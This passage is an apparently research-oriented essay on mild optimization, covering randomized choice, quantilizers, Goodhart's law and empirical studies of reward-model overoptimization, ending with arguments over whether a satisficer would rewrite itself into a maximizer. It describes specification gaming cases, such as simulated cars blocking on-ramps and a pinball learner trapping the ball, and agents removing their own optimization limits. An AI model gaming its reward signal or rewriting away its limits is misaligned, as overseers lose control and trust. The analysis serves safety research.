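The policy does make the agent's choice depend on what it gave up earlier. Defenders of money-pump arguments hold that only the options still available should matter. The pump against the coin-tosser needs the same assumption, because an agent that treats the first toss as final never buys a second. Money pumps therefore count against a preference for mixtures only when the agent also judges its situation afresh after each draw.

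Even against such an agent, a money pump is a serious threat only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades, and often it would be easier to deceive the agent about the facts. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, yet companies survive. For a designer who trusts the scores, the softmax agent's loss of 0.27 per choice is more serious, because it happens without an exploiter.

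### A coin toss as a hedge

An agent that doesn't trust a single probability distribution may have a reason to toss. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin to answer Ellsberg. Take Ellsberg's urn with 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture, and a bet that pays 10 if you name the color of the ball that comes out. You can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. If n balls are black, you win with probability

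½ · n/100 + ½ · (100 − n)/100 = ½,

whatever n is. Raiffa's point was that nobody needs to pay to avoid the unknown urn, because a free coin makes its odds known. For a maxmin agent, betting on black is worth 0, betting on red is worth 0, and the toss is worth 5. The mixture is strictly better than either of its parts.

Economists disagree about whether the toss still helps once it has landed. If the coin comes up heads, you hold a bet on black, and its odds are as unknown as before. Write f for the bet on black and g for the bet on red, and take the minimum over all possible urns P. Before the toss, the lowest expected payoff is

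min over P of (½ E_P[f] + ½ E_P[g]) = 5.

An agent that expects to judge the bet again after seeing the coin may instead calculate

½ · min over P of E_P[f] + ½ · min over P of E_P[g] = 0.

The second calculation assumes that the urn has no black balls if the coin lands heads and no red balls if it lands tails. No urn can meet both conditions, and the coin can't change what is in the urn. Only the first calculation is a sound forecast of the result. The second correctly predicts how a maxmin agent will feel after seeing the coin.

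The first calculation fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, because in their setting the state of the world is settled before any lottery runs, as if the ball were drawn and hidden before the coin was tossed. Whatever the ball's color, the chance of winning is one half. If the coin is tossed first and the agent sees the result, Zollman's complaint applies, because the agent thinks it is worse off than before the toss and wants to toss again. It would rather have a friend toss the coin and place the bet without reporting the result.

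### One treat and two children

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent can reasonably refuse to reassess its situation from scratch. In his well-known example, a parent has one indivisible treat and two children. The parent is indifferent about which child gets it but strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright, because a toss is fair. The daughter wins the toss. The son then asks for another, pointing out that the parent still prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister.

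If the parent's preferences depended only on what can still happen, the son would be right, and the same argument would apply after every toss. Machina replies that the son has already had his chance. The risk each child ran is over, but it still affects what the parent should do now. The parent therefore violates betweenness without being vulnerable to a money pump.

A defender of expected utility can describe the outcomes in more detail. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" may be worth more than "the daughter gets the treat because the parent chose her". The parent then maximizes expected utility by tossing the coin, but the toss is no longer a lottery over outcomes the parent could have chosen without it. This kind of redescription is too easy, since almost any behavior maximizes expected utility if outcomes can include enough detail. It is convincing here because people care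 about fairness for independent reasons.

This justification doesn't apply to a quantilizer, because the second-best plan isn't owed an equal chance and always taking the best plan wrongs nobody. But Machina's case does show that an earlier random draw can give an agent a reason to act, if something of value depends on respecting its result.

### Games and the problem of indifference

Random choice is best known from game theory. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone, both players choose by tossing a fair coin.

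If Bob shows heads with probability b, Ann's expected payoff is 2b − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2b from showing tails. When b is one half, both are 0, so Ann is indifferent among heads, tails and every mixture of them, as the linearity theorem requires. At equilibrium, then, she has no positive reason to toss a coin.

She does have a reason to toss a coin if Bob may predict her choice. Tossing guarantees her an average of 0 whatever Bob does, whereas if she always shows heads, she loses 1 every time once he notices. Zollman cites the poker professional Annie Duke, who found that an opponent, Erik Seidel, adapted faster than she could. Duke switched to a strategy that limited what he could gain by adapting, and she won.

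Ann is protected because Bob can't predict her, and she doesn't have to be uncertain herself. Zollman simplifies a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949. Both players put in 1. The bettor holds a hidden card between 0 and 1, and the responder's card is face up and shows, say, 0.6. The bettor may bet 2, and the responder can match the bet or decline. The bettor should always bet with a card above 0.6 and should bluff with a third of the lower ones. Instead of randomizing, the bettor can bluff with every card below 0.2 and never with a card between 0.2 and 0.6. The responder faces the same uncertainty, although the bettor follows a fixed rule. John Harsanyi later showed that small private differences in what players want have this effect in most games. Many game theorists now read a mixed strategy as a description of what the other players don't know.

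The quantilizer's guarantee also comes from a game, against an opponent who places hidden costs on the plans. In the 1,000-plan example, suppose the costs average at most 0.1. In equilibrium, the opponent gives every plan worth more than 0.5 a cost equal to the excess, so the best ordinary plan, worth 2.3, carries a cost of 1.8. The best quarter of the plans are then each worth exactly 0.5 after costs, and an agent that expected these costs would be indifferent between drawing from that quarter and always taking the top plan. Drawing at random helps only because the costs might be placed differently, such as a cost of 100 on the top plan.

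### Agents that forget

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives two good reasons to randomize. One is that an agent may have no more time to think, and the best option it has found so far may involve chance. A footballer taking a penalty can't reliably predict which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random gives an even chance of kicking the other way. An agent that could think for longer would lose this reason to randomize.

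The other reason is limited memory, which more thought doesn't remove. In one of Icard's examples, a driver will pass 35 stop signs at empty crossings. An officer is watching each one with probability 0.1, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but the driver has to remember how many they have skipped. For a driver with no memory, always stopping costs about 28.1 and always skipping has an expected cost of 70, while skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to about 27.4.

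This doesn't contradict the linearity theorem. If the driver tossed once at the start to choose between always stopping and always skipping, the expected cost would lie between 28.1 and 70. Tossing again at each sign produces sequences of stops and skips that neither fixed policy can.

In another of Icard's examples, about learning, an agent has to guess which of two coins it is watching, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that does so 90% of the time. It has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best fixed rule starts by guessing the 99% coin and switches permanently at the first tail. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. If the agent instead returns to its first guess with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees a head, it is right about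 77% of the time in the long run.

Icard also cites experiments in which pigeons earned food by producing every short sequence of left and right pecks equally often. They learned fixed patterns that balanced single pecks and pairs. For sequences of three, where the shortest pattern that balances them is eight pecks long, almost all the birds pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance.

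In Zollman's example, a forgetful agent's best plan is to choose at random, and she has no reason to abandon it when she acts. A professor must turn after the second of two identical barns and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Turning at the right place is worth 3, turning too early 0, and never turning 1. Her best plan is to turn with probability 1/4 at each barn she reaches, which is worth 9/8 when she leaves the office. At a barn, she thinks it is the second with probability 3/7, so turning for certain is worth 9/7. Zollman concludes that she will want to drop her plan, but 9/8 is the plan's value at the office. At the barn, keeping to the plan is also worth 9/7, so she is indifferent.

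Limited memory can justify a quantilizer when many machines act or one machine acts many times. Suppose a designer has 100 machines and wants the protection of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The designer could assign each of the 100 highest-scoring plans to one machine. If one of those plans has a hidden harm of 100, the average harm per machine is 1, which equals the quantilizer's expected harm, and no randomization is needed. The protection comes from spreading the choices out. Machines that can't communicate or remember their past choices can achieve roughly the same spread by drawing at random. A single machine that acts once can spread its choices only over the possible results of its own draw.

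### Why follow the draw?

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.25 has drawn a plan of average quality, worth 0.9. The draw gives no information about hidden costs. What reason does the agent have to carry out this plan?

An agent with a single utility function and a probability distribution it trusts has no reason to choose at random. It should take the best ordinary plan, which is worth 2.3.

A worst-case agent that judges the drawn plan on its own also has reason to abandon it. The whole hidden cost might fall on this plan, so its worst case is about −99, while a new draw guarantees 0.5. The agent would give up almost 100 to draw again, and would then have the same reason to reject the next plan. If it can't draw again, it will look for the plan with the best worst case. With a uniform base distribution, any plan could have a hidden cost of 100, so the agent switches to the plan worth 2.3,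 which a maximizer would also choose.

Drawing again also weakens the protection against harm. Suppose the agent draws again once whenever its first plan falls in the lower half of the top quarter. It now takes plans from the upper half three quarters of the time instead of half the time, so each of those plans becomes 1.5 times as probable, and the limit on expected harm rises by half. An agent that kept drawing until it got the top plan would have no protection left.

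The reason to follow the draw has to come from the rule as a whole. The guarantee of 0.5 belongs to the policy of drawing a plan and carrying it out, and it fails if the agent revises the result. The agent can act on this reason if it keeps evaluating the whole policy after the draw, counting what it would have done had the draw come out differently. A cost of 100 on the drawn plan is then one possibility among many, and in most draws the agent would have avoided it. This resembles the parent's answer to the son. The agent doesn't need to reason like this if it is a simple program that executes whatever it draws, since its designer has already done the reasoning. (An agent that could rewrite itself to remove the draw is another matter.)

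### Caution without chance

Someone might also choose at random only to avoid extremes. Sampling from the top 1% is an easy way to get a good plan that is probably not the strangest one, but randomness isn't necessary for this. In the 1,000-plan example, an agent that always takes the plan with the tenth-highest score gets about 1.7, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and never takes the exotic plan. However, a hidden harm of 100 in the tenth plan would affect this agent every time, so it lacks the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee for a single choice, which requires randomness.

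In best-of-N selection, chance determines only which options the agent considers. The agent then picks the best of them, so it never has to act on a random choice that it would rather reverse, and the method still limits how far the agent can favor any one option. The agent's only regret is that it didn't draw more options, which a limit on time or computation can explain.

Satisficing avoids the objection. A satisficer takes an option that meets its threshold and doesn't claim that a mixture would be better. It may look through the options in a random order, but any other order would be equally acceptable. A critic can still ask why it doesn't take a better option that it already knows about, but that is a different objection.

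Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also avoids the objection, because its rule compares only definite policies, judging each by its worst case over a set of world-models. With the black and red urn, a pessimist limited to definite bets would value each bet at 0, while tossing a coin to choose between them would guarantee an expected payoff of 5. A designer who wants a pessimist that never randomizes must therefore sometimes accept a lower guaranteed expected payoff.

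## Search that finds the proxy's errors

One argument for mild optimization compares the designer to a player in matching pennies, who has a reason to toss a coin because her opponent may predict her choice. A strong search for high scores tends to turn up the options with the most inflated scores, so it works against the designer much as an opponent would. The argument is that the designer can therefore also benefit from being unpredictable, even without an opponent.

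Demski makes this argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He counts quantilization as a mixed strategy and likes that a designer who is surer of the utility function can safely allow more optimization. His intuition is that representing uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimization, unless the representation is perfect. He says he may be wrong about this and, if so, would like to understand why.

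### Whether a search is an opponent

The 1,000-plan example shows how close the resemblance is. If each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exotic, exotic plans make up about 2% of the plans that score above 3, 60% of those that score above 5 and 96% of those that score above 6. This happens without anyone tampering with the scores. Exotic plans' scores are more spread out, so a search that keeps only high scores keeps a larger share of exotic plans than of ordinary ones.

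An agent with correct beliefs already accounts for this because it knows what share of high scorers are exotic. Its forecast of true utility is right on average however it chooses, even with the most thorough search. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same fact in a mathematical model of language-model training.

A fixed proxy's errors are in the same places whatever the agent randomly draws, so an agent that trusts a single distribution over those places gains nothing by randomizing. A commenter on Demski's post said that randomizing and mixing several metrics both reduce the damage when a designer mistakes a correlate of the goal for its cause. But the commenter also thought that either method could probably fix any mistake the other could, which leaves no special role for randomizing.

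Randomizing matters when someone reacts to the agent's decision rule. Suppose a purchasing agent always hires the best-rated of 100 suppliers. A crook who knows this can fake enough reviews to come first and win every contract. If the agent instead draws at random from the top 10%, the crook wins one contract in ten. But the crook can then register nine more companies, fake their reviews too, and win about nine contracts in ten. The quantilizer protects the buyer only if the base distribution is something the crook can't change, such as the record of past deliveries. Demski accepts that this kind of reasoning is compatible with Bayesianism, since an agent can have beliefs about how others will respond to its rule.

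When nobody reacts, selection does harm through the agent's wrong beliefs about the errors, and a stronger search makes the same wrong belief more harmful. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that every plan's error has a standard deviation of 1. If it searches 10 plans, it picks an exotic one about 0.4% of the time. With the same belief, it picks one about 28% of the time from 1,000 plans and nearly always from 100,000. Demski's intuition is therefore sound for agents with imperfect beliefs, but for a different reason than the one that makes Ann toss a coin.

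### Agents that aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, draws a different conclusion from the same worry. He objects to building agents that aim for a high output from a grader, his term for anything that scores plans, because such agents will look for the grader's weaknesses. An agent may use a grader without aiming for a high output from it. For example, someone planning a weekend may ask which plan sounds most fun and still want the fun itself. Someone who wanted only a favorable answer would gladly accept a plan that tricked them into giving one.

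On this view, mildness treats a symptom, because it limits how hard the agent optimizes against the grader but leaves it aiming for a high grade. Turner thinks this pressure on the grader comes from a particular design, and that agents can achieve their goals well without anything like a search for the highest-scoring plan. A defender of mild optimization replied that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader.

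The objection is strong against an agent that maximizes U, the proxy score. An agent that maximizes expected true utility rejects any plan that it expects to corrupt its own evaluation, because it treats the evaluation as evidence. But this helps only with errors that the agent can foresee. The agent that valued the exotic plan at 6 was aiming for true utility rather than a high grade, but it estimated that utility wrongly. Turner's distinction would remove one reason for exploiting a grader, but an agent that ranks very many plans by its own estimates would still tend to pick the ones it overestimates.

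### Heavy-tailed errors

How much an agent loses by misjudging the errors depends largely on their tails. An error has a heavy right tail if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a proxy that equals the true goal plus an independent error. They keep only the options in the top fraction α by proxy score and compute the proxy's correlation with the goal among them. Here α corresponds to a quantilizer's q. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal improves up to a point and then levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law, the correlation becomes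 negative, so tighter selection lowers the goal. They call this the strong form.

For power-law errors they derive a rough limit on selection. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options, selecting more tightly than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the designer shouldn't be more selective than taking roughly the top half. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and taking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, a correlation of 0.99 would still support selection down to about 2 options in 100 billion. A designer who has measured an impressive correlation on ordinary options therefore doesn't yet know how small q can be. That depends on the tails, where there are few data.

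*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy tails also defeat a KL penalty. Suppose that under the base distribution the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. A policy that seeks out such an error 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base distribution, raises its average proxy score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A policy that seeks out errors above 1,000,000 one time in 100,000 also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, the agent can get an arbitrarily large gain for almost no penalty. Its true utility hardly changes, because it nearly always does what the base distribution would do. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first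 policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The guarantee for KL-regularized choice requires a bounded exponential moment of the hidden cost. For a heavy-tailed error, that moment is infinite at any KL penalty β, so the guarantee does not apply. Conversely, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

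They get a similar result for an agent that takes any option scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors have heavy enough tails compared with true utility, the average true utility of the options above the threshold falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer with a very small q may do no better than sampling from the base distribution, although Taylor's bound still limits the harm.

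Independent errors can waste the agent's effort, but they can't make selection worse than a random draw. An option with true utility v passes a threshold t with probability P(X ≥ t − v), where X is its error. This probability never falls as v rises, so the options that pass are at least as good, on average, as the full set. Selection does worse than a random draw only if large errors fall on bad options more often than on good ones, as they would if an opponent placed them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the error's tail is thickest for options with very low true utility. Selection then makes expected true utility infinitely bad, even though the error averages zero at every level of true utility. Competition for resources can have a similar effect, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

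Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random words or word fragments, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so it wouldn't be worth using. They warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of true utility, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit would rule out this failure.

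### Quantilizers and reward models under test

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where a learner can game the proxy. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewards being far to the right, so the learner stays on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, the proxy rewards leaning forward, and the learner falls over instead of moving along. In Video Pinball, the proxy rewards points, and the learner traps the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely.

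Carey collected 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of people controlling these simulations, ranked them by proxy score and trained networks to copy only the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. He compared these quantilizers with a network that copied all the recordings and a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the reinforcement learner in all three environments. But only one, with q = 0.01 in Hopper, clearly beat plain copying, and in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the part of the reward that the proxy left out could never be positive. Small samples may partly explain the weak results against copying, since the top 1% of recordings was about 38 games in Hopper and fewer than four in Video Pinball.

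Most later tests concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and designers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is the proxy. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

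The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fit

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-N at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is d², this happens at four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate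 reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality.

Larger proxies and more data delayed or reduced the fall. A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping the optimization earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, this form of mildness is useful only to a designer who knows roughly where to stop. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a designer can learn little about the right limit for one method from the limit that suits the other.

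Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward and an independent error are both normal, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy, so this kind of error can't explain the fall. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Modeling doubt or limiting distance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared a limit on distance with a method that represents doubt about the proxy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. An answer on which the five disagree is one whose score deserves less trust. They combined the five scores in three ways:

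- the average,
- the lowest score,
- the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

The stopgap view favors averaging the five models' scores, if we treat the models as equally probable hypotheses about what people want. Taking the lowest score is maxmin choice over the same hypotheses. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the more realistic condition used deliberately wrong labels for 25% of the training pairs, because human annotators often disagree about that much.

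With best-of-N selection up to N = 12,500, the gold score did not fall under either the lowest score or the variance penalty. Under the average, it fell only with noisy labels. All three beat a single reward model, improving the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Under reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, the two cautious rules reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the fall required a weight of 0.2, and performance suffered considerably. Representing uncertainty therefore allowed a much weaker KL penalty, but in these experiments it didn't remove the need for one.

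This result doesn't refute the stopgap view, because five networks that differ only in their random starting points are a poor substitute for a posterior. They learned from the same data, so they may share their largest errors. Coste and colleagues note that the average fails if even one member greatly overrates an answer, while the lowest score fails only if all of them do. A Bayesian could say that the ensemble gave too little weight to the hypothesis that all high scores are suspect, and that the variance penalty is a crude correction. That may be true, but the designers improved the results without working out the better posterior.

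Running five large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less, in which one network has three output layers that each give a score. This network's gold scores were similar to those of three separate models.

### Which distance to limit

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept the single proxy and changed the limit. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Optimization can break this correlation by leading the agent to other situations and actions. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the highway went faster while those on the ramps waited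 indefinitely.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r as the correlation,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy in occupancy, meaning how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, so it can miss small changes in actions that add up over many steps to a very different situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy by that comparison, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. χ² also penalizes large departures much more heavily. If the policy makes something 1,000 times as frequent, the KL penalty on it grows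 with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while the χ² penalty grows with 1,000 itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
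|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every limit was far better than none. But the KL limit on actions hardly improved on the base policy for the pandemic and not at all for glucose, so in those cases it prevented nearly all improvement along with the damage. In the language-model case, occupancy and action limits are equivalent because the model gives a single answer. These figures show each method at its best setting, and choosing that setting required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

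A limit on divergence from a base policy is also only as good as that policy. For language models, the base policy is usually a network trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why a KL limit to such an imitator can be weak. A Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on strange hypotheses about what people would do in situations it has never seen, and an optimizer can exploit them.

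Suppose people would never take action X in a new situation. The imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that they always would, and otherwise assigns X a probability of zero. A policy that takes X then has an infinite KL divergence from the people, but a divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, from the imitator. After X has happened once, the imitator assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that people always take X, so further uses of X add nothing to the divergence. The policy can take X a million times within a limit of 10 nats.

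*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares this limit to the instruction "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which instead follows the instruction "Don't do anything I might never do". Such an imitator could give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. In the example, X would then have a probability of zero as long as the hypothesis that people never take it remained plausible. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the agent has to refuse to act, or ask a person, the rest of the time. It therefore continues to need human oversight, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

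### How much optimization the data can support

The most recent of these studies asks how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues model the answers' true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons between answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, they prove that

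gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term comes from the KL limit. For any positive t, this limit keeps the gain below K/t + tσ²/2, by the same inequality that gives KL-regularized choice its guarantee, and the best t makes this bound σ√(2K). The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the designer knows nothing special about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. With 10,000 relevant comparisons, this second limit becomes the tighter one at about 10 nats, and moving further from the base policy can't help.

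Whether moving further does harm depends on the proxy. In this model, if the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, the gain levels off and never falls, as the stopgap view predicts for an agent with correct beliefs. A trained reward model need not behave this way.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and by an approximation to KL-regularized choice. With both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M. It fit clearly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons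 would raise them by only about 40%.

The two ways of limiting optimization therefore performed alike, and the amount of data limited how well either could do. The study did not test an ensemble or any other uncertainty penalty. Among the studies described here, only the experiments by Coste and colleagues directly compared modeled uncertainty with a KL limit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined over outcomes provably tends to cause a catastrophe because of its competence, while simple or random behavior is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. This strongly supports limiting an agent whose goal is fixed and wrong. The designer still has to find the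 right limit, and the result doesn't show that an agent that could revise its goal in light of evidence would need the same one.

### What the tests leave out

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy itself manipulates the proxy, because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to do this, so they advised caution in extrapolating from the results.

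In the language-model experiments, the "true" reward is itself a model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their gold model could also be gamed with enough optimization, so the table has no entry for a language model trained on the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may make correlated errors, so a proxy and a gold model may both overrate the same bad answer, which would count as a success in the experiment. They also note a gap between the labels people give and what people want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

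These tests also report averages, while the case for quantilizers concerns rare disasters. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their policies on 128 prompts. If none of them led to a disaster, that would show with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 2.3%. A method could improve the average score and still make a one-in-a-million harm a thousand times as likely, and a comparison of this size would probably not detect it.

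Testing on a fixed set of prompts also can't show how a system changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions alter the user's tastes, and find that even there the strong Goodhart's law can appear after deployment.

Researchers can measure a failure only if they have written it into the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the true reward counts time spent waiting on an on-ramp because someone thought of commuting time. If a policy caused a harm that nobody had thought of, neither the proxy nor the true reward would include it, and the policy would get the same score as an otherwise identical one that avoided the harm.

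## Whether a mild optimizer would choose to stay mild

A limit on optimization helps only while it stays in place, and it could fail in several ways. The system might judge that it would do better as a maximizer and rewrite itself. It might keep its rule but randomly select a plan that puts a maximizer in charge. Or the people who run it might loosen the limit because a looser one seems to give better results. These problems need separate solutions, since an agent that fully endorses its own limit can still build a maximizer if it happens to select a plan that does so.

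### The satisficer on the game show

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to change its own program has an easy way to reach its threshold. Suppose its utility U is the number of paperclips it makes and its threshold is an expected utility of 9, so that a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Therefore

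E[U | a maximizer of U acts] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U acts].

If the satisficer could reach 9 by some plan, it could also reach 9 by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the details. This is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximizers.

The inequality shows that a satisficer may accept this route but, as several commenters pointed out, not that it prefers it. A satisficer that already expects 9 paperclips has no reason to change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is itself an act that reaches the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not reach it.

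A commenter supplied a case where staying a satisficer fails. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he gives her 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9. Her expected utility is then

½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and expect ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9. Becoming a maximizer meets her threshold and staying a satisficer doesn't, so she rewrites herself before the toss. With a threshold of 8.5, she would have had no reason to.

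Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she applies her threshold separately at each decision. If she applied it once, to complete strategies, she would choose "turn down the 9 if I win" and carry it out. Armstrong accepted this point and concluded that a satisficer that chooses complete strategies will often act like a maximizer already, and that it might turn itself into one as a precaution if it isn't sure of working out every strategy beforehand. This conclusion is too strong in general, because when several strategies reach the threshold, such a satisficer can still take any of them, including a modest one.

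In the game show, Sally wouldn't build another satisficer, since it would get only 8.5 on her behalf. This is also a counterexample to Arbital's entry, which treats satisficers as reflectively consistent because they would accept building another satisficer. Armstrong wrote in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) that satisficers are neither reflectively stable nor reflectively consistent.

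### Satisficers with nothing to change

Some commenters thought the argument depended on an odd definition. They would instead cap the agent's utility, so that it equals the number of paperclips up to 9 and stays at 9 beyond that. This agent is indifferent between the host's two offers. It expects a utility of 8.5 whether or not it rewrites itself, so it has no reason to do so. The definitions also differ on long shots. A 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which satisfies Armstrong's satisficer, but it is worth almost nothing to the agent with capped utility.

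Armstrong replied that an agent with a ceiling is a maximizer of a bounded utility function. Such an agent keeps its goal because it was not mild in the first place. In the end, the two sides disagreed only about which agent should be called a satisficer.

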